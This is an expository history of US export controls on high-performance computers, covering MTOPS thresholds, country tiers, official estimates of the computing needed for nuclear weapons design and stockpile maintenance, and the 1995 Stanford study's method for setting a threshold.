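# Estimating the computing needs of nuclear weapons and other military applications for export policy

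## What an export threshold for computers was meant to do

An export control is a law that requires a company to get its government's permission, called an export licence, before shipping certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Department of Commerce grants or refuses licences for dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Computers are dual-use because a machine that forecasts the weather can also run simulations for a weapons laboratory with the same hardware. Governments therefore could not control computers by listing the ones made for war, as they do with artillery shells. They needed a measurable property to stand in for military usefulness, and for the most powerful machines they chose speed. A control threshold is the speed above which an export needs a licence or falls under special conditions.

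The policy began with the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep Western technology from adding to the Soviet bloc's military strength. In 1991 Marlin Fitzwater, the White House press secretary, described its members as the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's briefing for the US Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), CoCom met in Paris, kept a common list of goods and could block a sale by any member. It broke up in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries the controls should target.

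Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer exported from the United States to a communist country needed explicit approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, describes how the strictness of these controls varied with the politics of the day. The Ford administration let Control Data Corporation sell large Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, but the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several similar sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, by then its only serious competitor in high-performance computers, to regulate sales of these machines jointly. The two governments used a list that named the ten or so fastest machines until 1991, when they replaced it with a numerical performance threshold.

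### The unit and the limits

The threshold was set in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of a rating that CoCom had adopted in 1990 under the name composite theoretical performance. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department's licensing office, gives the full formula. One multiplies the rate R at which each processing element completes its operations, in millions per second, by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers thus counts in full and 32-bit arithmetic at two thirds. One then adds up the elements, the fastest at full value and the others at a discount that depends on how they are connected. McLoughlin and Fergusson give about 6,500 MTOPS for a single Itanium processor and 190,000 for a popular server with 32 of them. The formula uses only properties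 of the hardware, so nobody runs a program to obtain the rating. It does not measure how long the server will take over a given task, which also depends on the software, the memory and how well the task divides among the 32 processors. Goodman and colleagues describe the rating as designed to be simple and independent of any application.

The main US limits in this unit were as follows. The figures for 2000 to 2002 come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) and a rule in the Federal Register (2002).

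| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 | Military and civilian buyers in tier 3 countries |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 and 12,300 | Military and civilian buyers in tier 3 countries |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 countries, with no separate military limit |
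| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 countries |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 countries |

The figures in the column mark the start of different controls. In 1991 and 1994 they were the levels at which special safeguards began, such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine or audits of its usage records. Ordinary licences started much lower, at 260 MTOPS for controlled destinations in 1994. From 1996 the figures mark the level at which a sale to a tier 3 country first needed an individual licence. Even so, the figures rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in eleven years, nearly a thousandfold, and officials defended the later increases mainly by citing the spread of faster computers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the typical new desktop of 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, several times the 1996 limit for a Chinese or Russian military buyer. In April 2006 the Commerce Department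 replaced MTOPS with a new formula (Bureau of Industry and Security, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, 2006).

### Four tiers of countries

The tiers date from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), which carried out a reform that President Clinton had announced the previous October. The Bureau sorted every country into one of four groups. Tier 1 countries, which included Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and a few others, could buy computers of any speed without an individual licence. Tier 2, with most of Latin America, South Korea, South Africa and several Central European states, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 held China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the rest of the former Soviet Union, and the Middle East. Tier 4 held the countries that the US government classed as supporters of terrorism,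 among them Iran, Iraq and North Korea, and the policy was to refuse them licences. A country's tier depended on its record on non-proliferation agreements, its relations with the United States and the risk that it would pass a machine on. The Bureau changed the lists as diplomatic relations changed, and in August 1999 it moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to tier 1 (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999).

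The limit depended on the buyer's identity only in tier 3. The Bureau's example in the 1996 rule was a graphics workstation of 5,000 MTOPS. An American firm could ship it to a civilian customer in India without applying for a licence, but needed one if the customer was an Indian military body or a nuclear or missile programme. This distinction depended on the exporter knowing who the customer was, and it failed in at least one case. After the United States had refused several sales for nuclear-related purposes, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, the site where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiation. In 1997 Congress, worried about proliferation, required exporters to give advance notice of any tier 3 sale above 2,000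 MTOPS, whoever the buyer was.

### What officials said the controls were for

The stated purposes were military throughout. On 7 June 1991, the day after the talks with Japan ended, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) called supercomputers a strategic concern, particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles. The following March, *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (Bush, 1992) listed different interests at stake: cryptology (making and breaking codes), strategic defence (chiefly against ballistic missiles) and submarine warfare. Goodman and colleagues give the last item as anti-submarine warfare, the hunt for other countries' submarines.

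Neither man attached an amount of computing to any of these purposes. Fitzwater gave the figure of 195 MTOPS two paragraphs after he mentioned nuclear weapons, but he did not connect the two. The earlier history of the number does not suggest that anyone else had either. When the Commerce Department first published a proposed definition of a supercomputer, in December 1988, it set the line at 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a machine of the 1970s. Officials seem to have taken a well-known supercomputer as their yardstick, which they could do without knowing how a bomb designer or a codebreaker would use it.

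### Control, sales and need

A government can base an export threshold on what it is able to control, without considering military need. In January 1985 the Commerce Department removed personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT from the control list because nobody could stop their spread, however useful they might be to an adversary. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) turned this idea into a test. A product counted as an uncontrollable commodity if it met six of eight conditions, including a million units produced, a price under $25,000 and a volume under one cubic metre. None of the conditions concerned military use. Supercomputers were much easier to control because they were heavy, few in number and dependent on the maker for years of service. The subpanel also expected desktop computers to pass the threshold then in force within the year, which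 would have raised the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. It called for serious consideration of a threshold that would adjust automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the most powerful machines in existence.

A threshold can also be set by looking at the market. Arquilla (1996), in *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*, put world export sales of high-performance computers at roughly $35 billion a year and the American share at about 80 percent, so a limit that cut into a popular class of machine was expensive. By the early 1990s, workstation makers were finding their products classed as supercomputers. A government that cared only about sales could set the threshold from sales figures alone. Goodman and colleagues wanted to weigh the sales gained against the military applications given up, which requires knowing how much computing those applications need.

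The remaining basis for a threshold is need, the only one that by itself requires an estimate of how much computing military work takes. The government lists the applications it wants to deny, finds out how much computing each takes, and sets the limit just below the least demanding one it can still deny. Goodman and colleagues built their framework around this procedure and assumed that some important military problems cannot be solved without high-performance computers.

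The Bureau of Export Administration combined arguments from control and need when it explained the 1996 rule. It wrote that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too widely available to control within two years, and that machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above had "a significant number of strategic applications". It gave no comparable reason for the 2,000 MTOPS limit on military buyers, though American negotiators had been asking Japan since 1993 to accept that figure as the definition of a supercomputer.

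Arquilla thought the government had focused too much on what it could control and too little on the power of its rivals. He asked why it should make it easier for a class of machine to spread, even if the spread was inevitable. He cited Britain, which restricted exports of steam engines during its naval rivalry with France in the mid-nineteenth century and raised French costs by more than 35 percent. But he acknowledged that France went on to build a steam engine industry, and that India, which Washington had long kept from buying fast computers, had by 1995 built machines of about 3,000 MTOPS, twice what Russia or China then had. The British example changes the aim of a threshold from denial to delay, and the two aims call for different estimates of need.

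### Three meanings of need

The computing power a weapon "needs" can mean the power of the computer actually used, the least power that would suffice, or the most that would help. These amounts can differ greatly.

The computer actually used is the easiest to establish, because one can simply ask the laboratory. But it is a poor guide to what anyone else would need, because laboratories replace their machines as better ones come on the market. The power of the computers in use therefore rises from year to year even where the problem stays the same.

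The minimum requirement for an application is the least powerful computer with which someone can usefully carry it out. To find it, Goodman and colleagues asked practitioners for the smallest configuration they could work with and looked up its rating. The minimum often depends on a deadline. A codebreaker may need the key within 24 hours, a missile-warning system must have its answer in minutes or less, and aircraft designers work best if results are ready the next morning. For a problem of fixed size, the minimum tends to fall over time because better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. The minimum also depends on what counts as useful. An American designer who wants results overnight will name a more powerful machine than a foreign designer who is content to wait a month, and the study's figures came from people who worked on the American side.

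The maximum useful computing power for an application is the level past which more computing no longer improves the result. Goodman and colleagues also give an upper figure, but theirs is the most powerful system that anyone can build, afford or find installed at a given date, so it reflects supply. The maximum useful level may be well above that figure, and some problems may not have one. Engineers who get a faster computer usually make the simulation finer and keep finding uses for the extra speed.

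If the aim is to deny a country an application altogether, the threshold should be based on the minimum computing power the application requires. A country that can already buy or build a computer that powerful can run the application even if the United States refuses to sell it a faster one. An official who wants only to slow an adversary down, as Arquilla did, can justify almost any threshold by citing the most computing power that would help. The power of the computer actually used is the easiest of the three figures to cite, but it does not suit either aim.

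## How much computing nuclear weapons design was said to need

Nobody disputes which computers the American designers of nuclear weapons used. They had no electronic computers for the first bombs. Harlow and Metropolis (1983), in *Computing & Computers*, write that the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico began in 1943 with desk calculators, which broke down so often that Metropolis and the physicist Richard Feynman began repairing them. The laboratory then ordered electromechanical punched-card machines of the kind businesses used for accounting. To check these machines, a group of people, mostly wives of the scientists, did the same calculation with desk calculators, each person doing one step, and for a while they were ahead of the machines. Dust on the relays caused an error in at least every third step of the machine calculation, though the method tolerated small errors. Goodman and colleagues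 write that mechanical calculators were enough for the first weapons. They leave out the punched-card machines, but they are right that the designers had no electronic computer.

Weapons designers began using electronic computers at the end of the war. The ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania ran the first calculations for a hydrogen bomb in 1945 and 1946, and it did in minutes what took the punched-card machines days. Los Alamos built its own computer, the MANIAC, and from 1953 it bought powerful commercial machines: several IBM models, the Control Data 6600 in 1966 and later Crays. In 1983 Harlow and Metropolis still expected the laboratory to need much more computing power. The programs that designers relied on when the United States stopped testing in 1992 ran on machines that performed between a few hundred million and a few billion operations per second. By 2001 a $700 desktop computer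 was at least as powerful as the supercomputers of the late 1980s.

The computers that weapons laboratories bought do not show how much computing the work required, because laboratories buy faster machines as they appear, whether or not the problem has changed. Designs also became more complicated over the same decades, so some of the growth in computing reflects harder problems, and the purchase record does not separate the two causes. The wartime record proves that a first bomb is possible without an electronic computer, but its designers included John von Neumann and Enrico Fermi, and they confirmed their work with a full-scale explosion. A country with fewer good physicists might want a computer to compensate for part of that shortage.

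### Estimates of the minimum

In 1990, some officials in the first Bush administration wanted to sell supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India. Opponents objected in The Washington Post (1990) that all three countries had secret nuclear weapon and missile programmes. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, made the technical case against the sales in *Designing the Third World Bomb*. It called the supercomputer the most powerful tool known for designing nuclear weapons and pointed out that American designers no longer tested anything physically until they had optimised it by simulation.

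Those designers, however, had fitted their programs to the results of many earlier nuclear tests. A country that bought the same computer would not get those results with it. The opponents also showed that supercomputers greatly helped an experienced laboratory, but not how little computing a less ambitious designer could manage with, which is what governments need to know to set a control threshold.

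On 22 June 1990 Jack Worlton, a computing consultant, issued a technical report called *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Design of Nuclear Weapons*. Goodman and colleagues cite it to support their judgement that designing nuclear weapons never required enormous computing power. They add that a personal computer is enough for basic design. They turned to the Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, for a figure in MTOPS.

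*The Role of Supercomputers in Modern Nuclear Weapon Design*, a department paper dated 27 April 1995, said that a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run "fairly robust" simulations of nuclear weapons if it ran nothing else at the same time. A single processor of the Cray C90, then one of the leading American supercomputers, had almost the same rating. But 1,400 MTOPS was just below the 1,500 MTOPS at which the United States and Japan defined a supercomputer, so by the government's own definition a designer could do this work without one. "Fairly robust" does not specify how accurate the simulations had to be, or for what kind of weapon.

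In November 1995 Goodman and colleagues judged that designing first-generation nuclear weapons, the kind a country builds first, required less than 1,500 MTOPS. Later generations, they judged, required at least 1,500 MTOPS together with nuclear tests. The 1,500 figure is somewhat suspect, because it was then the legal definition of a supercomputer and they report no calculation behind it. But its exact value mattered less, since they had also concluded that nobody could any longer control the spread of computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A government could therefore get a computer that met the minimum for an advanced weapon. It could not buy the test data, however, and Goodman and colleagues thought that without those data no computer then available was likely to be enough.

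They still thought that export controls would hinder countries that already had nuclear weapons, by limiting the simulations those countries could run in place of tests. Judging this argument for delay requires knowing how much a 10,000-MTOPS machine adds for a laboratory that already has a 5,000-MTOPS one, which they did not estimate.

### Why test data mattered more than speed

A program that simulates a nuclear explosion needs some numbers that physicists cannot work out from theory alone. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) describes how American designers used computers to judge whether a design was feasible, exploded it underground, and used the measurements to calibrate the program. The calibrated program gave useful predictions for small changes to the same design. It was unreliable for designs far from anything they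 had tested, because nobody knew whether the calibration still held.

A faster computer runs the same program sooner or in finer detail, but the calibrated numbers remain as uncertain as before. In principle, physicists could replace the calibration with a full calculation of the underlying physics, and then they would not need the tests. Goodman and colleagues noted in 1995 that no existing computer could run such a program. Lawrence Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, also wrote in its magazine, Science & Technology Review (1998), that a precise calculation of everything that happens in a thermonuclear explosion needed computing power that did not yet exist.

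In 1989 Senator John Glenn warned that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without ever exploding a device. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, connects this warning with the worry, common when the controls took shape, that governments such as those of Iraq or North Korea would design weapons on supercomputers and test them only "virtually". This was implausible for an advanced weapon, because a government that had run no tests of its own could check its program only against results stolen from someone else. Glenn may well have been right about simple weapons, but a supercomputer would have contributed little to designing one.

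The Energy Department gave test data the same weight in its next assessment. In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security told the department to assess the risk of selling computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. The department finished in June 1998, a few weeks after India and Pakistan had exploded nuclear devices underground. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), summarises the department's conclusion that the effect of a new computer depended on how complex the weapon was, and even more on whether the country had good and relevant test data.

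### Different programmes, different answers

The Energy Department thought personal computers were adequate for a new nuclear state's weapons work, because such a state would probably manage only rudimentary designs. No export threshold could have denied it that much computing power, because a limit low enough to do so would have covered ordinary office computers.

The department named a range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS for India and Pakistan, and it thought both countries might now make better use of such machines because of their tests in May. The tests gave them new data for calibrating a program, whereas India had previously had data from only one explosion, in 1974, and Pakistan had had none. By then Indian engineers were already building machines in this range. Energy Department officials estimated the performance of the country's Param computers at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India had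 refused to let them test one.

The department reasoned in the opposite direction about Russia, which had tested so often that a faster computer could add little beyond some confidence that its existing weapons still worked. It expected the greatest effect on China, particularly under a ban on all nuclear tests. These judgements imply that the value of a computer first rises with the amount of test data a country has and later falls, because a country needs some data to make much use of the computer but can manage without it once it has a great deal. A single limit for all four countries could not reflect these differences.

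A House of Representatives select committee led by Christopher Cox looked more closely at China in 1999. It judged that Chinese designers could use computers of 2,000 MTOPS and above for nuclear warheads but did not need them. It thought machines of between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS were useful for estimating the effect of modest changes to a warhead using two-dimensional models, which assume the weapon is symmetrical, but called the machines' precise value unclear. It said China would need complete three-dimensional models, requiring one million MTOPS or more, to assess major changes without a test or to follow the ageing of existing warheads.

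The most powerful computers American firms had exported to China by then were two machines of about 10,000 MTOPS, sold in 1998. The committee was definite about a level a hundred times higher than this, but vague about the range in which China may have bought some 600 American computers since 1996. It also believed that stolen American test data would greatly reduce the computing power China needed. If so, counter-intelligence could protect American security as much as any limit on the speed of exported computers.

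By early 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee was asking what would happen if the government lifted controls on exporting much faster computers, between 2,000 and 40,000 MTOPS, to tier 3 countries. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information* (2000), dated 10 February, discusses performance thresholds for weapons design software. The laboratory examined how useful each class of hardware, from desktop PCs to the largest supercomputers, was for weapons design and how far a government could control it. It also considered clusters, in which a buyer links many ordinary computers from the open market. That October the Commerce Department raised the tier 3 limit to 28,000 MTOPS.

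Sorted by task, the published figures run from a personal computer to a million MTOPS.

| Task | Computing power | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple designs in a new nuclear state | A personal computer | Energy Department, 1998, in GAO |
| First-generation weapons | Below 1,500 MTOPS | Goodman and colleagues, 1995 |
| "Fairly robust" simulations | About 1,400 MTOPS | Energy Department, 1995, in Goodman and colleagues |
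| Second and later generations | At least 1,500 MTOPS, plus tests | Goodman and colleagues, 1995 |
| Indian and Pakistani weapons after the 1998 tests | 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS | Energy Department, 1998, in GAO |
| Modest changes to Chinese warheads | 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS | Cox Committee, 1999 |
| Major changes to Chinese warheads, or their upkeep, without tests | 1,000,000 MTOPS or more | Cox Committee, 1999 |

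The figures for India and Pakistan, and the lower one for China, are ranges in which a computer would be useful. The others are estimates of what would suffice or of what the task required. Using the lowest number in the table as the minimum requirement for a bomb, and the highest as the reason for controlling computers, would combine two programmes that have very little in common.

### Russia's request for an American computer

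Maintaining old weapons became a separate computing problem when governments gave up testing. On 24 September 1996 the United States, Russia and other countries signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United States had by then begun a stockpile stewardship programme to keep its existing weapons reliable without test explosions, largely through simulation and non-nuclear experiments. Russia wanted to do something similar but lacked the computers.

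*Export Controls* (Johnson 1997), testimony to Congress for GAO, has the fullest account of what followed. In the early summer of 1996 Russia's Minister for Atomic Energy wrote to the American Energy Secretary, expressing concern about the export limits and proposing talks about a Convex SPP 2000, a computer more capable than any known to be in Russia. When the Americans asked what it was for, the minister said it would help maintain Russia's nuclear stockpile. He said some other computers, for which two American manufacturers had sought licences the previous autumn, were for civilian work at the weapons laboratories Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. According to press reports, this work was monitoring pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere.

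In its September statement *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), GAO estimated that Russia's military and nuclear laboratories probably had no computer above about 3,500 MTOPS. It inferred this from trade data, since only the United States and Japan made faster machines and neither was known to have sold any to Russia. Livermore officials told GAO that the Russians could link smaller computers into a more powerful system, but did not know whether they had done so. The same statement rated the largest Convex, with 64 processors, at about 34,500 MTOPS. Seven months later Johnson gave Congress a rating of 22,275 MTOPS for a Convex with the same number of processors. By either rating, the Convex was at least six times as powerful as any computer the Russian laboratories were thought to own.

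The American government was willing to help Russia keep its weapons safe and secure, but it insisted that joint projects remain unclassified and not improve the performance of Russian nuclear weapons or contribute to their design. Safety and security were hard to separate from performance. Johnson notes that Los Alamos defines a weapon's performance as essentially equivalent to its reliability, and the Russian minister wanted the computer to ensure reliability. A computer that can check old warheads can also run calculations for new ones. Johnson doubted that the United States could easily devise safeguards to detect such use, even where the laboratory had bought the computer for civilian research.

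The Commerce Department returned the pending licence applications without approving or refusing them, saying it knew too little about how the laboratories would use the machines. In December 1996 the State Department told the Russian ministry that the applications conflicted with American policy, which aimed to keep powerful computers away from any work that supported nuclear weapons. Russia found other sellers. According to press reports, Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70 in the autumn of 1996 for $650,000, and a distributor in Europe sold the ministry an IBM machine for $7 million, both apparently without a licence. The ministry reportedly told one company that it would model water pollution, but its officials later stated that the computers would serve the nuclear stockpile. Linked together, the machines at Chelyabinsk-70 would have reached about 9,000 MTOPS, and the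 ministry's other purchases could have raised this to about 14,000.

According to Johnson, the American decision depended on who the buyer was and what it intended to do. He reports no estimate from either government of how much computing the Russian stockpile needed. The Energy Department later judged that computers would contribute less to Russia's programme than to China's, which suggests that the Convex would have been a convenience, though the minister evidently thought it worth asking for.

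### One hundred trillion operations per second

The United States set a far higher goal for maintaining its own weapons. In 1995 the Energy Department started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which was to produce a computer capable of 100 trillion operations per second by 2004. That is 100 million MTOPS if each operation is counted as a theoretical operation. The units do not match exactly, but the order of magnitude is clear. The goal was at least 2,900 times the rating of the Convex and about 70,000 times that of the workstation in the Energy Department's 1995 paper.

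Officials tied the programme's deadline to the ageing of both weapons and people. Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998) reports that by 2004 half the weapons in the American stockpile would be past their design lifetimes, and the laboratories would have lost half of their institutional expertise. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *High-Performance Computing for National Security* (2002) adds that the planners wanted the new machines while at least half of the designers and engineers with experience of underground tests were still at work. In the laboratory's view, only these people could properly compare the new simulations with the old test results.

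The figure of 100 trillion operations per second has less support. Los Alamos reported that "some experts" thought stockpile assessment would take 100,000 times the computing power that designing new weapons had needed. Dividing 100 trillion operations per second by 100,000 gives one billion, or roughly 1,000 MTOPS. This is close to the 1995 estimates of 1,400 and 1,500 MTOPS, so the large American figure for stockpile assessment is compatible with the small ones for weapons design.

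Maintaining nuclear weapons took much more computing than designing them. Designers had aimed for symmetrical weapons, which they could simulate in two dimensions, and they could resolve remaining doubts with a test explosion. Ageing introduces irregular defects that break the symmetry, so the laboratories needed three-dimensional models, and they could no longer check the results with a test. By May 2002, Los Alamos and Livermore had each completed a three-dimensional simulation of an entire weapon explosion. One of these simulations ran for nearly 3,000 hours on one of the fastest computers in the world.

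The scale of the effort also followed from choices that other countries did not have to copy. The United States used to replace its nuclear weapons every decade or so, and Los Alamos worried about defects partly because this had stopped. A country that kept replacing its warheads would have fewer old ones to simulate. Goodman and colleagues expected other nuclear powers to have simpler safety measures that would need far less computing. The American goal reflected what it took to keep old weapons, without tests, at a level of confidence that American officials would accept, so it was a poor guide for export officials judging what Russia or China required.

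Progress towards the goal was quick. In Science & Technology Review (2000), Mark Seager, who led the work on these machines at Livermore, said the programme was halfway there on a logarithmic scale. Demand also grew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later warned that at projected levels of funding the programme would reach its nuclear weapons milestones late or not at all. By the end of 2012 the laboratories' computers were at least 100,000 times as powerful as in 1992, but nobody there concluded that they now had enough computing power. The experts at the start of the century had also named a factor of 100,000, although they had measured it from the needs of weapons design.

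The National Academies committee reported in 2023 that people often ask the laboratories "How much is enough?" and said the answer depends on the goal of the simulation. Scientists can routinely use existing machines to try out different modelling assumptions and compare the results with experiments, but no computer is powerful enough to reproduce every relevant process at its true scale in space and time. The committee also explained that a stockpile already developed and certified still needs more computing because the weapons are slowly moving away from the designs that the tests confirmed. Some of the original materials are no longer in production, manufacturing methods have changed, and components age. Each change makes the old calibration less trustworthy, and the laboratories have to replace it with more detailed physics.

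The committee expected this to take computing at and beyond the exascale, which means a quintillion (a million trillion) operations per second. Livermore's El Capitan, built for the stockpile, reached about 1.7 quintillion on the standard benchmark in November 2024, about 17,000 times the goal for 2004. The committee had written the year before that a complete calculation of some processes inside a weapon would typically need more than an exascale computer can provide.

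## The Stanford studies of 1995 and 1998, which derived a threshold from military needs

Officials setting an export limit must consider not only how much computing one kind of weapon requires, but also other military uses and the computers that buyers can already get elsewhere. Goodman and colleagues complained in 1995 that the United States had controlled fast computers for many years without rigorously examining which applications it was protecting. Their study was the most explicit attempt of the period to work out a limit from those applications.

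Two of the three authors, Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott, had worked on the subject before. Goodman taught information systems at the University of Arizona, and Wolcott had written his doctoral thesis on Soviet high-performance computing. With three Russian specialists, they had written *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), on how far governments could control high-performance computers. One of the Russians headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory that later obtained IBM computers without a licence.

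Early in 1995 a group of government agencies, chaired by the National Security Council, wanted an evaluation of the supercomputer agreement with Japan before the two countries met again later that year. The researchers had about three months for the new study, from late April to late July. President Clinton announced his reform of the controls in October, a month before Stanford published the study.

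### Three premises

Goodman and colleagues argued that export limits on computers make sense only if three premises hold. First, some problems of great importance to national security can be solved only in a severely degraded form, or not at all, without a high-performance computer. Second, some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue those problems. Third, the computers have features that allow governments to control where they go.

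The policy has no purpose if nobody needs the machines or no adversary can use them. A country that designed an advanced fighter on an imported supercomputer, for example, would gain little if its factories could not build the aircraft. The policy also cannot work if governments cannot control the machines, however dangerous the applications are. The authors thought all three premises had held during the Cold War, when few cases were known of an adversary secretly acquiring and using a Western machine of this class.

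The premise about need also assumes that speed is the property of a computer that matters most for these problems, and that a single number, the MTOPS rating, measures speed adequately. The study accepted both assumptions for the calculation and criticised them at the end.

To test the premises, they looked for a range of thresholds that would satisfy them. The range starts at the lower bound of controllability, which is the performance of the best computer whose spread governments can no longer prevent. It ends at the upper bound, just below the least demanding application that a limit can still protect. If L is the lower bound and m is the minimum requirement of an application, the threshold T should satisfy

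L ≤ T < the smallest m that is greater than L.

The policy fails if no important application needs a computer faster than L, because the controls would then have nothing to protect. It also fails if the fastest computers on the market are barely faster than L, since almost no computers would be left to control.

This formula has no term for the adversary. Goodman and colleagues left foreign policy officials and the intelligence agencies to judge which countries could make use of the computers, and provided only a table indicating in general terms what selected countries could do. The calculation therefore tests need and control, and assumes that someone abroad can exploit the machines.

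### Finding the lower bound

A computer can be beyond American control because Western firms sell it too widely to track, or because a country of concern has built it or already obtained it elsewhere. The lower bound is the performance of the fastest such machine. The researchers surveyed Russia, China and India, where engineers could not make fast chips and so had tried combining many slower ones. China's Galaxy-II, which passed its official tests in 1992, performed 400 million floating-point operations per second. India's Param 8600, from the same year, had a peak of 1.5 billion and used processors that anyone could buy. In Russia, the economic collapse had ended nearly all the Soviet-era projects.

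By 1995, however, Western workstation makers were also combining processors, and their ordinary commercial products had overtaken nearly everything built in the three countries. The lower bound therefore depended on what Western firms were selling.

Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree. They named six properties that affect it: a computer's size, its age, how easily the owner can upgrade it, how many the maker has sold, whether dealers sell it, and the price of the smallest version. Manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could sell before losing track of them ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Upgrading made control particularly difficult, because a buyer could import a small version of some machines, below the control threshold, and add processor boards later without the maker's help. In March 1994, for example, a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge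 cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18.

The authors judged that the most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995 were the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the Cray CS6400. Both makers were confident that they knew where nearly every cabinet was, but they could not know how many processors the owners had added later.

The study assumed that a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when production is nearing its end and a second-hand market develops. This made forecasting possible, because the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming on sale in 1995. The lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. The authors expected it to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

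The Stanford studies excluded networks of linked workstations when setting the lower bound, although nobody could control those networks at all. The connections in such a network were typically ten to a hundred times worse than those inside a single large machine, so networks did well on problems that divide into independent parts and badly on problems whose parts constantly exchange data. No single figure could have been right for both kinds of problem. Leaving networks out made the lower bound too low for problems that divide easily, but counting a network as equal to a single computer of the same total speed would have made it too high for closely connected ones.

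### Asking engineers for the least they could use

For the military side of the calculation, the researchers started with a Defense Department database covering about 700 applications of high-performance computing. Most of the data described the computers people were using or expected to want. To find the least powerful computer that would suffice for each application, the researchers had to interview the people who ran the programs. In three months, they could do this for only a small fraction of the 700.

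Goodman and colleagues asked, "What is the least computational power that would be sufficient to execute your program?" Engineers are not used to thinking this way. The researchers observed that engineers' current computers almost always seem barely adequate to them, and conceded that answers to the question might be "rather subjective".

Most of the engineers measured speed in floating-point operations. When the researchers could not identify the exact machine and look up its rating, they estimated an equivalent in MTOPS. They admitted that they were recording what practitioners did and believed. To establish a true minimum, they wrote, one would have to analyse the structure of each problem and try different methods and machines on it.

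The final graph showed the minimum requirements of about 600 research, design and testing applications beside a list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. Since the interviews covered so few applications, most of the 600 values presumably came from the database and reflect the computers in use. If so, they tend to overstate the minimum. This error matters a great deal close to the lower bound, because an overstated requirement makes an application look as if an export limit could still protect it. It hardly matters for the many applications at the bottom of the graph that needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, since these were beyond control anyway.

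The authors divided the applications into nuclear weapons, cryptography, conventional weapons and military operations. They rejected nuclear weapons and cryptography as grounds for a threshold, because a country could do essentially all the basic work in both fields with computers below the lower bound. About two thirds of the research and development programmes they examined could also make do, to some degree, with networks of computers whose export could not be controlled.

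The applications that remained above the lower bound included one cluster at 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS and another at 10,000 to 15,000. The higher cluster came largely from military operations, in which a computer often has to process sensor data as fast as it arrives.

### The four options

Goodman and colleagues wanted the threshold to lie above the speeds at which manufacturers sell many computers and below the speeds that a cluster of applications requires. A government that raises its limit to that point gains sales and gives up control of few applications. If it raises the limit past the cluster, it loses control of many applications and usually gains few sales, because few customers buy the fastest machines. The authors warned that a point with both advantages might not exist.

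Applied strictly, the formula would have put the threshold below the first application above 4,200 MTOPS. But very few applications lay between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and the authors were willing to give those up to raise the threshold to the edge of the cluster. They set out four ranges.

| Threshold (MTOPS) | Reason for choosing it | The authors' judgement in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 to 5,000 | Controls everything that can be controlled | Marginally workable through 1995, rapidly obsolete in 1996 and 1997 |
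| 5,000 to 7,000 | Gives up very few applications not already lost at 4,000 | At 7,000, workable through 1996 |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | Frees more computers for sale | Little reason to choose it, since it gives up the lower cluster, including radar and acoustic sensor work |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | Frees still more computers for sale | A significant and unnecessary loss, including military weather prediction and simulation of nuclear blasts |

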